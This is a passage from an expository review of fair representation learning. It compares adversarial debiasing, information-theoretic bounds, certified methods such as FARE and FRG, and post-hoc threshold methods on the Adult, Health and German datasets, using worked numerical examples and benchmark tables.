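Gupta and colleagues report no attacker test for Health. They trained ordinary classifiers to predict the Charlson index from each representation and measured the largest parity gap between any two of nine age groups. On Adult, they did the same with income as the prediction target and sex as the group. These classifiers correspond to the indifferent buyer in LAFTR's scenario.

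They score each method from 0 to 1 by the share of desirable combinations of accuracy and parity that it can reach across its settings. A score of 0 means that no setting was more accurate than always guessing the most common outcome while keeping the parity gap smaller than the gap in the true outcomes.

| Method | Adult, logistic regression | Adult, random forest | Health, logistic regression | Health, random forest |
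|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt-ARL | 0.180 | 0.110 | 0 | 0.015 |
| Adversarial Forgetting | 0.092 | 0.025 | 0.173 | 0.067 |
| LAFTR | 0.235 | 0.089 | – | – |

LAFTR has no Health scores because it can handle only two groups. On Adult, its score falls by more than half when a random forest replaces logistic regression, even though the representations are the same, so a developer who tested only logistic regression would have been too optimistic about LAFTR. Gupta and colleagues' own method, which limits the information about s without an adversary, scores about 0.3 in all four columns.

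Some of the adversarial representations led to larger parity gaps than a network trained on the original data with no fairness constraint. A buyer who scaled the columns as a routine step could therefore have made less fair predictions than someone who trained such a network.

### Earlier attacks and the claim of "perfect invariance"

Other researchers had found similar leakage from tweets in 2018, before the audit. That same year, Moyer and colleagues trained new attackers on three kinds of representation, using networks with zero to three hidden layers. On representations from Xie and colleagues' method, the attacker predicted sex on Adult with 88.8% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for always guessing the majority class. On German, it predicted age group with 81.1% accuracy, compared with 72.5% for the majority class.

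The attacker had the same design as Xie and colleagues' adversary, which had performed badly during training, so lack of capacity can't explain the difference in performance. Moyer and colleagues report that the encoder and adversary got stuck in local minima. They acknowledge that they may have accidentally built a stronger attacker.

Methods without an adversary also leaked hidden information. On Adult, the attacker reached 88.2% accuracy on Louizos and colleagues' autoencoder. When Moyer and colleagues used logistic regression as the attacker, they reproduced the original result, which had suggested that the autoencoder leaked little.

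A year later, Jaiswal and colleagues claimed "perfect invariance" to gender on German and complete invariance on Adult for their method, Unified Adversarial Invariance. Their evidence was a two-layer network that did no better than the majority guess. This is a stronger probe than logistic regression and could in principle solve the two-bit example. But its results differ sharply from Moyer and colleagues' on the same dataset:

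| Representation of Adult | Attacker accuracy in Moyer and colleagues | Attacker accuracy in Jaiswal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 88.8% | 89% |
| Louizos and colleagues | 88.2% | 67% |
| Moyer and colleagues | 77.6% | 68% |
| Unified Adversarial Invariance | – | 67% |
| Always the larger group | 67.5% | 67% |

The 89% would show that the two-layer probe can detect leakage, but it may be Moyer and colleagues' figure, rounded. For the two methods in the middle, the probe detected almost no leakage, while the earlier attackers had detected a lot. The representations may have differed, since these two methods also predicted income less accurately in the 2019 comparison. The claim for Unified Adversarial Invariance is therefore unproven, though not refuted. Gupta and colleagues did not test it, and a convincing check would need scaled inputs and several kinds of attacker.

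Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, ran a much larger test of this kind. They trained 225,000 models and ran 110,000 attacks with automated machine learning, software that searches for a good model without manual tuning. They conclude that a method has serious trouble removing s if it always gives the same record the same h and stores h at full numerical precision. Such an encoder can give almost every distinct record its own h, which leaves an attacker plenty of detail to exploit. Gupta and colleagues likewise found encoders without random noise particularly prone to hidden bias. However, Moyer and colleagues' encoder adds noise and still leaked information about s on Adult.

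### An encoder with a calculable best attacker

Balunović and colleagues designed an encoder for which they can calculate the best attacker, instead of trying more and more of them. Their method, fair normalizing flows, uses a separate invertible encoder for each group, so every h could have come from exactly one possible woman's record or one possible man's record. The best attacker calculates how common each of these two records is in its group, corrects for any stretching of the data by the encoders, and guesses the group with the higher value.

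As with LAFTR, the best attacker's score limits the parity gap of every classifier built on h, but here the developer can calculate that score.

For tables made up of categories, such as their version of Adult, the encoder that leaves the best attacker with the lowest score is easy to describe. List the possible records in each group from most to least common, and give records at the same position the same code. Suppose there are only three possible records, X, Y and Z, with these shares:

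| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Men | 20% | 50% | 30% |

On the original records, the best attacker guesses "woman" for X and "man" otherwise, which gives a balanced accuracy of 65%. The encoder gives one code to women's X and men's Y, a second to women's Y and men's Z, and a third to women's Z and men's X. The three codes have shares of 50%, 30% and 20% in both groups, so no attacker can do better than chance.

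This pairing ignores the outcome, so it can give the same code to women with record X, who mostly have high incomes, and men with record Y, who mostly have low ones. That code is useless for predicting income. A second version pairs records only within the same predicted outcome, and the fairness weight sets how often the encoder uses each version.

On Adult, income accuracy was 84.4%. The calculated limit on an attacker's balanced accuracy was 61.1%, and the attacker that Balunović and colleagues trained reached 59.6%. This is much less leakage than in the adversarial representations. However, a limit of 61.1% still allows a parity gap of up to 22 points (2 × 0.611 − 1). Perfect prediction of income would produce a smaller gap of 19 points in Zhang and colleagues' test set, which is the difference in base rates there.

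The calculation also depends on how common each record is, which the developer has to estimate. If the estimates are slightly wrong, the true limit can be higher, and the developer usually can't calculate by how much. In the experiments, trained attackers stayed within the estimated limits. To make estimation easier, Balunović and colleagues dropped some columns, which lowered accuracy on Health from 80.1% to 76.1% before they applied any fairness method. The method then cut the parity gap there from 0.39 to 0.08, with a 3.9% drop in accuracy.

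### If only one classifier will use the representation

Leakage matters much less when only one known classifier will ever use h. A lender that trains its own classifier and never shares h can measure that classifier's fairness directly by counting its approvals and errors in each group, whatever else h contains.

The lender's counts apply only to the classifier it tested and to similar applicants. If the lender retrains the classifier on the same h, or replaces logistic regression with a random forest, the new model may use information that the old one did not. The lender would then need to measure the gaps again before using the new model.

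## Setting a limit on unfairness in advance

A lender with a legal or internal fairness target would rather set a limit on a classifier's gap before training than only measure the gap afterward. Researchers use "controllable" to describe several ways of doing this. In some methods, the developer chooses a fairness weight, trains the model and then measures the gap. In others, the developer states a limit, such as a parity gap of 8 points, and the training procedure adjusts the weight until the model meets it. A model can meet the limit on its training data but exceed it on new people, so some methods also certify the limit statistically. A few let the operator change the limit after training.

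### What exact parity costs

No form of control can remove one particular cost. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that if a classifier satisfies demographic parity exactly, then

error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ difference in base rates

A group's rate of positive predictions can differ from its base rate only through mistakes, so the group's error rate is at least that difference. Suppose the invented lender, whose base rates are 60% and 30%, approves r% of each group. The error rates are then at least |60 − r| and |30 − r| points, which add up to at least 30 points for any r. The lender's pooled code reaches this minimum, with errors for 30% of group A and none of group B.

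A parity gap in the classifier lowers the bound by the size of the gap. If a lender allows a gap of 10 points, the minimum sum of the groups' error rates falls to 20 points. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) restates the result for a single group. Under exact parity, at least one group has an error rate of half the base-rate difference or more.

In Zhang and colleagues' Adult test set, 10.9% of women and 30.0% of men earn over $50,000, so under exact parity the error rates for women and men must add up to at least 19.1 points. Women are only a third of the data, so a classifier that was right about every man and wrongly predicted a high income for 19.1% of women would be wrong about just 6.4% of people overall. Real classifiers on Adult are wrong about roughly 15% of people, so the bound doesn't rule out parity at that error rate. Zhang and colleagues' model without an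 adversary already had error rates of 7.1% for women and 17.4% for men, which add up to 24.5 points.

Zhao and Gordon's own experiment on Adult has the same feature. They trained a network with an adversary on its last hidden layer and varied the fairness weight. The two groups' base rates differ by 19.7 percentage points.

| Fairness weight | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' error rates | Parity gap (points) |
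|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8% | 19.0 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 |

Every sum is well above 19.7, even without an adversary, so these results agree with the theorem but hardly test it. They are more useful as an example of tuning a weight. A weight of 0.1 had no effect. Raising the weight from 1 to 5 cut the parity gap by 8 points and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, while raising it from 5 to 50 cut the gap by only another 0.4 points and lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. A developer could not have known beforehand that 5 was the good value.

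### Letting training choose the weight

Song, Kalluri and colleagues, in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, let the developer state a limit ε and leave the weight to the training procedure. Their goal is to

maximise I(x; h | s) subject to I(h; s) < ε

The first quantity is the information h gives about the rest of the record when s is already known. The second is the information h gives about s, written I(h; s). Neither can be calculated exactly, so the method uses two substitutes for I(h; s). C₁ is an upper bound on the information h contains about x and s together. Keeping C₁ below the limit is safe, but it also removes useful information. C₂ is an adversary's score. It is less restrictive, but it is reliable only if the adversary is close to the best possible one.

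The encoder and decoder then minimise

L_x + λ₁(C₁ − ε₁) + λ₂(C₂ − ε₂)

where L_x is the reconstruction error and the λs are Lagrange multipliers, a standard device for optimising under constraints. The multipliers act as fairness weights that change during training. After each step, a multiplier moves by a step size times the amount by which its constraint is broken. If the limit ε₂ is 0.10, the current C₂ is 0.16 and the step size is 0.5, then λ₂ rises by 0.03. It keeps rising until the encoder complies. If C₂ then drops to 0.08, λ₂ falls by 0.01 and the encoder can keep a little more information.

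With fixed multipliers, the ε terms are constants and don't affect the trained model. Song and colleagues show that the prototype method, the variational fair autoencoder, Edwards and Storkey's method and LAFTR all approximately minimise this objective with fixed multipliers. For LAFTR, λ₁ is 0 and λ₂ is γ/β. To make these methods meet a limit, users have to find the right weights by trial and error.

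Searching for suitable fixed weights takes a lot of computation. At each of four limits, a single run with learned multipliers kept more information about the record than any of 25 runs with different fixed weights. In another test, on Adult, the researchers set simultaneous limits of 0.1 on the information relevant to demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity. One run with learned multipliers met all three limits, with 0.08 for demographic parity and 0.09 for equalized odds. Doubling the fixed weights until every limit was met took 12 times as much computation.

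The paper describes its limits as interpretable by non-experts, which seems optimistic. A compliance officer who has to keep approval rates within 8 percentage points of each other has no obvious way to tell whether a limit of 0.1 units of mutual information is strict enough.

### From information to a parity gap

Gupta and colleagues, who also carried out the audit in the previous section, supply the missing conversion. They prove that

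I(h; s) ≥ g(π, Δ)

where π is one group's share of the population, Δ is the parity gap of any classifier that uses only h, and g increases with Δ. For small gaps, g is close to π(1 − π)Δ²/2, with information measured in natural units (one is about 1.44 bits). A limit on information therefore implies a limit on the parity gap of every later classifier.

In the Adult dataset, about 67% of people are men. The formula guarantees a gap of at most 0.20 if I(h; s) is at most about 0.67 × 0.33 × 0.20²/2 = 0.0044. The total uncertainty about sex is 0.64, so this limit is less than 1% of the information needed to identify it. Halving the permitted gap divides the limit by four.

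The formula is much stricter than necessary. In one of Gupta and colleagues' own results, a representation with about 0.035 units of information led to a gap of about 0.15. For that gap, the formula would have required 0.0025 units, or 14 times less.

Their training method, Fair Contrastive Representation Learning (FCRL), tries to

maximise I(y; h | s) − β I(h; s)

Conditioning the first term on s matters when base rates differ, because rewarding I(y; h) would then also reward some of the information that the second term penalises. I(y; h | s) measures only what h adds about y once the group is known. On Adult, the conditional version sharply reduced the parity gap with a slight loss of accuracy, while the version with I(y; h) lost more accuracy for the same reduction.

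To put an upper bound on I(h; s), Gupta and colleagues use the identity

I(h; s) = I(h; x) − I(h; x | s)

which holds because the encoder computes h from x and random noise. They overestimate the first term by comparing each person's distribution of h with a fixed bell curve. They underestimate the second with a matching task, in which a scoring function has to pick out the record that produced a given h from among other records in the same group. This is contrastive estimation. An overestimate minus an underestimate is an overestimate, so the result is an upper bound, and no adversary is involved.

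When the later classifier was a small neural network, FCRL again scored about 0.3 on the audit's scale for both Adult and Health. The next best method, a version of Song and colleagues' approach, scored 0.251 on Adult and 0.202 on Health.

However, the trained encoder has a weaker guarantee than the theorem suggests. The researchers found that FCRL worked better when they counted the matching term twice, but the quantity they then minimise is no longer an upper bound on I(h; s). The contrastive estimate can also be biased, because it draws its true matches and comparison records from the same dataset. The developer still chooses β and then checks the gap, although the theorem would allow them to set a limit in advance.

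### Certificates from a short list of codes

LAFTR's limit on later parity gaps, already proved in *Provably Fair Representations* (2017), depends on the best attacker's score, which nobody can calculate for an ordinary neural encoder. In FARE, Jovanović and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing the encoder only a short list of possible outputs. Their encoder is a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of questions about their records. Everyone in the same leaf gets the same h.

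Suppose the tree has three leaves, which contain 50%, 30% and 20% of group A and 40%, 30% and 30% of group B. The best attacker guesses "A" in the first leaf and "B" in the third, and its guess in the second doesn't affect its score. That score is 0.10, which is also the largest possible parity gap.

These shares come from a sample, so the true shares may be less even. FARE calculates a confidence interval for the mix of groups in each leaf, takes the unfavourable end, and combines these values into a limit on unfairness that holds with 95% confidence. The limit is tighter when the sample includes more people and generally looser when there are more leaves, because each leaf then has fewer people.

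To build the tree, FARE picks the question that gives the lowest value of

(1 − γ) G_y + γ (0.5 − G_s)

where G is 2p(1 − p) for a leaf in which a share p of people have the attribute. G is 0 if everyone in the leaf is the same and 0.5 for an even mix. The tree therefore looks for leaves that are uniform in outcome and mixed in group. Training takes a few seconds, and the leaves are easy to read. In one tree with six leaves, for US census data, one leaf holds everyone older than 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science.

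Jovanović and colleagues require a practical certificate to hold for the finite sample the data owner has, without assumptions about the data's distribution or the buyer's choice of classifier. It must also give a useful limit on unfairness for real tabular data. Fair normalizing flows don't meet these requirements because they rely on estimates of how common each record is.

On Health, with age as the protected attribute, one FARE representation gave 79.3% accuracy and a parity gap of 26.2 points, with a certified limit of 39.1 points. The researchers trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half of them designed to be as unfair as possible, and all 24 had parity gaps below the limit.

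The certificates are much less informative when buyers predict new outcomes. For five diagnosis groups, the most accurate FARE representations with an observed gap of at most 20 points had certified limits of 48 to 73 points. A buyer with other plans for the data could discriminate a great deal before reaching such a limit. FARE also doesn't let the owner set the limit directly, so the owner has to keep adjusting the tree until the certified limit is low enough.

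### FRG: stating the limit and the confidence

In October 2025, Luo, Wang and colleagues published a method that takes both numbers as inputs. Fair Representation learning with high-confidence Guarantees (FRG) asks for a limit ε on the parity gap and an acceptable failure probability δ. It works as follows:

1. Set aside a random 10% of the training data.
2. Train an encoder on the other 90%, aiming to keep the parity gap below ε.
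3. Freeze the encoder and train an adversary to predict s from h, using the same 90%.
4. Apply both to the 10% set aside, and calculate an upper confidence limit on the adversary's parity gap.
5. Release the encoder if this upper limit is at most ε. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The second step is candidate selection. The encoder is a variational autoencoder, and a Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit, much as in Song and colleagues' method. A provisional adversary gets one to ten updates for each candidate, because retraining it from scratch would be too slow. Poor candidates lead to more refusals but don't invalidate the guarantee, because the later steps decide whether to release the encoder.

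The adversary in the third step is there to find the largest parity gap that any buyer could produce. For yes-or-no predictions and two groups, Luo and colleagues use the identity

parity gap = |Cov(ŷ, s)| / Var(s)

Cov is the covariance, which measures how far ŷ and s move together, and Var(s) is the variance of s. If q is the share of people with s = 1, and a and b are the positive prediction rates for s = 1 and s = 0, then the covariance is qa − q[qa + (1 − q)b], which simplifies to q(1 − q)(a − b). The variance is q(1 − q), so dividing the covariance by the variance gives a − b, the gap. For the invented lender's original decisions, the covariance is 0.0525 and the variance is 0.25, which gives a gap of 0.21. Because Var(s) is fixed for a given population, the adversary with the largest covariance also has the largest gap.

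### A worked fairness test

The test pairs each person from one group with a person from the other and subtracts one prediction from the other. The average of these differences estimates the adversary's parity gap. With m pairs and a standard deviation of d, the upper confidence limit is

average + t × d/√m

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.65 for δ = 0.1. The test also calculates a lower limit, in case the gap runs the other way, and uses whichever is larger in absolute size.

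Suppose ε is 0.08, and the adversary outputs "yes" for 26% of one group and 21% of the other. The observed gap is 0.05 and the standard deviation is about 0.6.

| Pairs | Margin of error | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.022 | 0.072 | Encoder released |
| 500 | 0.044 | 0.094 | No Solution Found |

Both rows have the same encoder and the same observed gap, but 500 pairs are too few to rule out a true gap above 0.08. Ruling that out would take about 1,100 pairs.

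Small limits therefore need a lot of data. Luo and colleagues' version of Adult leaves about 2,500 people for the test, of whom about 800 are women. If each person appears in only one pair and the standard deviation is the same, the margin of error is 0.035. To meet a limit of 0.04, the observed gap can then be at most 0.005.

FRG makes only one attempt. After a refusal, the developer can't simply train another encoder and test it on the same people, because each unfair encoder has up to a 10% chance of passing by luck. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 65%.

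δ limits how often the whole procedure releases an unfair encoder, with refusals counted as successes. Setting δ = 0.1 therefore doesn't mean that a released encoder is 90% likely to be fair. If every candidate were unfair, FRG would release at most 10% of them, but every one it released would be unfair.

### How FRG and its rivals did on new data

The experiments used three tables, with δ at 0.1 throughout.

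| Table | People | Protected attribute | Outcomes predicted | Limits tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 41,000 | Sex | Income; sex itself | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Health | 55,000 | Sex | Charlson index; age over 50; sex itself | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| California census income, 2018 | 195,000 | Marital status (5 groups) | Income; marital status itself | 0.16 to 0.48 |

Luo and colleagues compared FRG with six earlier methods, including LAFTR, FCRL, FARE and Song and colleagues' method. Where possible, they tuned each earlier method to meet each limit on validation data for the first outcome in the table. For each limit, they trained every method on 20 randomly drawn training sets and counted how often the parity gap on separate test data exceeded the limit.

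FRG stayed within the limit at least 90% of the time and returned an encoder at least 90% of the time. LAFTR, as mentioned earlier, failed on new data. FCRL, Song and colleagues' method and the method of *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* also often broke the limit, even for the outcome used in tuning. All four failed more often at smaller limits and when the later classifier tried to predict the protected attribute itself. Tuning had evidently fitted them to the people in the validation set.

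FARE also stayed within the limits, but its certificates were often several times larger than the limit the researchers wanted. FRG tended to predict better than FARE, especially at small limits.

Twenty training sets are enough to detect a method that fails often, but too few to confirm a failure rate of 10%. A method that fails 10% of the time has about a 12% chance of no failures in 20 trials, and one that fails 20% of the time has about a 1% chance.

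An encoder can also pass the test but be useless for prediction. In a stricter trial on Adult, with ε at 0.035 and δ at 0.01, the result depended on how much candidate selection widened its confidence interval to allow for reusing the training data. FRG never returned an encoder when the interval was widened by a factor of 1.5 or less. It always returned one at factors of 2 and 2.25 or above, but the AUC for predicting income was only 0.59 at 2 and fell to 0.50, the same as guessing, from 2.25 up.

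### What the FRG guarantee assumes

The proof assumes the best possible adversary. The held-out data protect against a lucky sample, but an encoder like those in the audit could still pass if this particular network fails to predict sex from its output, even if a better one could.

How the adversary is trained could make this worse. According to the identity, it should maximise covariance, but Luo and colleagues train it to predict s by standard methods. If one group is much larger, such an adversary may predict that group for everyone, as in Madras and colleagues' example. If it always predicts "man", the observed gap and standard deviation are both zero, so any encoder would pass. The measured failure rates are somewhat reassuring, but they cover only the later classifiers that the researchers trained.

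They also tried a version that didn't assume a good adversary. It used Gupta and colleagues' theorem to convert the limit on the parity gap into a limit on information, and then tested that limit. On Adult, with a parity gap limit of 0.20, this version kept the gap close to zero but predicted income poorly. The theorem is so strict that the encoder had to discard far more information than the parity limit required, so they had to rely on a good adversary to get a useful representation.

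The other main assumption, as with LAFTR's limit, is that future people come from the same population as the training data. FRG can also limit violations of equalized odds by running the test separately for each true outcome, using half of δ each time.

### Changing the limit after training

If a regulator tightens a limit after a model is in use, FRG requires training a new encoder. FCRL can save some of this work by starting from the existing model and changing β in small steps. Gupta and colleagues produced 30 different balances between accuracy and parity on Adult with 780 passes through the data, compared with 6,000 when they trained each from scratch. Each new balance still requires a new encoder, and any classifier built on the old one would have to be replaced.

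For a lender that controls its own classifier, moving the cut-offs is much cheaper. An existing method, FairBayes, trains a model to estimate each person's probability of a positive outcome and then uses a different cut-off for each group. If the groups make up shares p₁ and p₀ of the population, the cut-offs are

1/2 + t/(2p₁) and 1/2 − t/(2p₀)

At t = 0, men and women both need a score of 50%, which gives the most accurate classifier if the estimated probabilities are right. If two-thirds of people are men and t is 0.1, men need a score of 57.5% and women need 35%. If the limit changes, a quick search finds the smallest t that brings the parity gap within it, without retraining.

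*Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) trains the model so that moving the cut-offs later loses less accuracy. The loss comes from people whose decisions differ between the most accurate cut-offs and the ones that give exact parity. Refusing a man with a score of 57% when the cut-off is 57.5% loses 0.14 correct decisions on average, because he has a 57% chance of a positive outcome and a 43% chance of a negative one. For a man with a score of 51%, the loss is 0.02. If many of the affected scores lie close to the exact-parity cut-off, slightly relaxing the limit first corrects the mistakes that lose the most accuracy. The training objective therefore pulls these scores towards that cut-off, while a second term keeps them accurate.

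The researchers compared five methods on Adult, COMPAS and two sets of photographs. They scored each method by the range of good combinations of accuracy and parity it could reach, and higher scores are better. These are the averages and standard deviations over five runs on Adult and COMPAS.

| Method | New training for each limit? | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | Yes | 0.724 ± 0.072 | 0.819 ± 0.060 |
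| FairBiNN | Yes | 0.755 ± 0.055 | 0.841 ± 0.074 |
| YOTO | No | 0.649 ± 0.047 | 0.644 ± 0.133 |
| FairBayes | No | 0.785 ± 0.041 | 0.760 ± 0.084 |
| Sakata and Fukuchi | No | 0.801 ± 0.038 | 0.816 ± 0.038 |

The main attraction of Sakata and Fukuchi's method is that it did about as well as the two methods that need a separate model for every limit. Its lead over FairBayes on Adult is small compared with the variation between runs, so a lender with similar data might do just as well with FairBayes, which is simpler. YOTO, which feeds the desired balance into a single network as an extra input, did worst in both tables.

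The method works only for two groups and yes-or-no outcomes, and it doesn't yet cover equalized odds. The lender must know each applicant's group at the time of the decision and openly apply different cut-offs to the groups, which the law may not allow. The cut-offs are also guaranteed to meet the limit only on the sample used to set them. With 500 people from each group and approval rates of about a quarter, the true parity gap could easily differ from the measured one by 5 percentage points. A lender who wants a guarantee would need to test the cut-offs on held-out people. That test is simpler than FRG's because it checks only one classifier and doesn't require training an adversary.

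## Adversarial training compared with other methods on tables

Many methods for fair classification have no adversary. The simplest add a penalty to the classifier's loss that grows as the two groups' predictions move apart. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, from December 2025, compares adversarial debiasing with two such penalties and an ordinary network on the Adult dataset. The protected attribute is sex, and the equal opportunity gap is the difference in true positive rates between men and women.

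| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap (points) | Equal opportunity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 85.6% | 16.5 ± 0.9 | 8.4 ± 3.2 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.6% | 16.3 ± 7.5 | 14.2 ± 8.6 |
| Penalty on average scores | 82.4% | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 20.2 ± 1.1 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz penalty | 83.0% | 2.1 ± 0.9 | 2.4 ± 1.2 |

The adversary lowered accuracy by four points and left the average parity gap almost unchanged. The standard deviation was 7.5 points, so some runs must have reduced the gap substantially while others widened it. Zhang and colleagues used an adversary to cut the equalized odds gap on the same dataset by about 90%, but they published only one run per model.

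### What the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty computes

Suppose a model gives everyone either a low or a high score. Among women, 80% have a low score and 20% a high one. Among men, the shares are 60% and 40%. The penalty depends on how likely two randomly chosen people are to have the same score:

- two women: 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68
- two men: 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52
- a woman and a man: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

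It combines these three numbers as

−log [0.56² / (0.68 × 0.52)] = 0.12

The result is zero if both groups have the same distribution of scores. It grows as the scores of a woman and a man become less likely to match, relative to those of two people of the same sex. Real scores are continuous and rarely match exactly, so the method measures closeness with a kernel, a function that is 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The kernel's width sets how close two scores must be to count as similar. Louizos and colleagues used an older distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, whose square adds and subtracts the same three numbers. In this example it is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08.

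Training with such a penalty should be steadier than training with an adversary because there is only one network and one quantity to minimise. The software recalculates the penalty from the current scores in every batch, whereas an adversary's measurement of the same difference is usually a little out of date.

But the penalty also has a sensitive setting, the kernel width. None of the seven widths the researchers tried on Adult gave both high accuracy and a small parity gap. At widths of 0.5 and 1, accuracy was 24.8%, what a model would get by predicting a high income for everyone. At a width of 2, accuracy was 76.9% and the gap was 12.8 points. From 5 to 20, accuracy was between 82% and 86%, but the gap was 16 to 22 points, similar to the ordinary network's or larger. The researchers recommend a width of around 10 and say they used it in their main experiments, but the gap at 10 in this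 test was 20.3 points. It is unclear why the main result is so much better.

They also searched more widely for a good fairness weight for their own method, trying 15 values between 0.000001 and 150 for the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty and 10 values between 0.5 and 3.5 for the adversary. This problem is common in such comparisons. Researchers know their own method best and have an incentive to keep adjusting it until it works, while they usually try a standard list of settings for a rival method.

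### FairContrast and the German credit ratings

*FairContrast*, from October 2025, is a weak comparison for the same reason, but it covers all three standard tables. Its encoder learns from pairs of people. On Adult, it pairs each high-earning man with a high-earning woman, and everyone else with a person of the same sex and income class. Training makes the representations within a pair similar and pushes other people's away. A classifier trains on h at the same time. The method has no separate fairness term, so a developer cannot directly ask for a smaller gap.

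Adversarial Forgetting is the only adversarial method in the comparison, and one of the two methods that failed Gupta and colleagues' audit. The table gives the average accuracy and the largest parity gap across five runs.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Ordinary network | Adversarial Forgetting | FairContrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 84.5%, 18.6 points | 84.1%, 16.4 points | 84.4%, 2.6 points |
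| German, age | 78.5%, 31.3 points | 68.0%, 9.6 points | 78.0%, 1.0 points |
| Health, nine age groups | 84.6%, 64.7 points | 81.7%, 57.3 points | 84.3%, 41.4 points |

In the German credit dataset, about 70% of borrowers are good risks. Labeling everyone a good risk would therefore be about 70% accurate, with a parity gap of zero. Adversarial Forgetting had lower accuracy and a larger parity gap than this.

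FairContrast's own figure for German is hard to believe as an estimate for new borrowers. The younger group has only about 190 people. Even if all 1,000 people were test cases and the true gap were zero, sampling error would be about 3 points at an approval rate of 80%. A gap of at most 1.0 points in all five runs would require a lot of luck, or a choice of settings that happened to suit the test data.

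### Two broader benchmarks

Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) ran 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets in *FFB*, without including a method of their own. They prepared the data the same way for every method, used the same two-layer network on all tabular datasets, and tried a range of fairness weights.

With most methods, a larger weight gave a smaller fairness gap, but the results of adversarial debiasing were scattered and changing the weight did little to control them. The best balance of accuracy and fairness on tables came from the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a penalty that uses kernels to measure how strongly predictions depend on s.

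However, LAFTR had the steadiest fairness gaps during training, and it also has an adversary, so evidently not every adversary causes instability. Han and colleagues trained adversarial debiasing with gradient reversal and fixed weights between 0.2 and 4. Zhang and colleagues had needed a growing weight and a shrinking step size to get their model to train at all well, so the benchmark is better evidence about a simple version of the method than about a carefully tuned one.

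In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on tables about income, credit, reoffending, bank deposits and healthcare. Members of the team developed two of the eight, MAAT and MirrorFair, but none of the methods described below. Reweighting gives more weight to training rows from under-represented groups. Equalized odds post-processing changes a trained model's predictions to make error rates more similar across groups.

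The table shows how much higher each rate was in the favoured group than in the other group, in percentage points. Each figure is a difference between averages over 32 tasks, with 20 runs per task.

| Method | Positive predictions | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 9.9 | 10.5 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 10.8 | 0.5 | 9.9 |
| Reweighting | 6.1 | −1.5 | 2.4 |
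| Equalized odds post-processing | 7.3 | 2.9 | 3.6 |

Adversarial debiasing nearly eliminated the average difference in true positive rates but barely reduced the average difference in false positive rates. Which method looks best therefore depends on the measure. These averages can make a method look fairer than it is, because gaps in opposite directions on different tasks cancel out.

Adversarial training lowered the favoured group's rate of positive predictions by 2.6 percentage points and raised the disadvantaged group's by only 0.6. It significantly lowered the disadvantaged group's rate in 4 of the 32 tasks, while no other method did so in more than 2. But the disadvantaged group's true positive rate rose by 4.3 points on average, so qualified people in that group benefited. By contrast, high-earning women had gained almost nothing in Zhang and colleagues' income test.

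Some of the change may not come from fairness training. A quarter of the tasks start from a random forest, which an adversary can't train by gradient descent. If Chen and colleagues replaced the forest with a neural network in those tasks, the comparison also includes the effect of changing the model.

### Adversaries with an exact solution

One way to avoid an adversary that lags behind is to choose a type whose best settings have a formula. Ridge regression, for example, predicts s from a weighted sum of the numbers in h and penalises large weights. Let H be the table of representations, with one row per person, and let **s** be the column of group labels. The best weights are

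w = (HᵀH + cI)⁻¹ Hᵀ**s**

where c sets the penalty on large weights and I is the identity matrix. The software can solve this equation at every training step. It can also work out how the solution would change if h changed, and pass that information back to the encoder. The encoder then always trains against the best adversary of this type.

A weighted sum would still miss the two-bit code from the section on attackers, in which neither bit alone helps predict the group. If the bits take the values −1 and +1, their product is +1 for everyone in group 0 and −1 for everyone in group 1. A kernel version of ridge regression can use such products without the developer having to list them, and its solution still has an exact formula. With a suitable kernel and a small penalty, it would recover s almost perfectly, so the encoder would get a useful signal where logistic regression gave none.

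For a batch of n people, the kernel version has to solve n equations in n unknowns, so doubling the batch makes this step about eight times slower by standard methods. The solution is the best adversary only within one family, so a different attacker may still recover s from the finished representation.

The HSIC penalty can be seen as such an adversary. For two groups of fixed size, it is proportional to the square of the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference in average output between the groups that any function in a certain family can produce. A formula gives this best function without training. HSIC's good results in Han and colleagues' tests therefore suggest that the problems with adversarial debiasing come more from training the second network than from using an adversary, but they don't prove it, because the methods differ in other ways too.

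### Adversaries for boosted trees

Many developers would not use a neural network for tabular data, because ensembles of decision trees have long been among the most accurate models for it. In Kenfack and colleagues' tests on census data, two tree ensembles with no fairness training averaged 74.4% and 74.5% accuracy, compared with 72.8% for logistic regression.

A tree asks yes-or-no questions, and training can't adjust these by tiny amounts as it adjusts a network's weights. Gradient boosting gets round this by adding trees one at a time. Each new tree learns to predict how far each person's score should move, and in which direction. An adversary that sees only the score can contribute to this target:

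(y − ŷ) + λb(r − s)

The first part is the ordinary target, the difference between the true outcome and the predicted probability. In the second part, s is 1 for men and 0 for women, r is the adversary's estimate of the probability that the person is a man, b is the adversary's weight on the score, and λ is the fairness weight.

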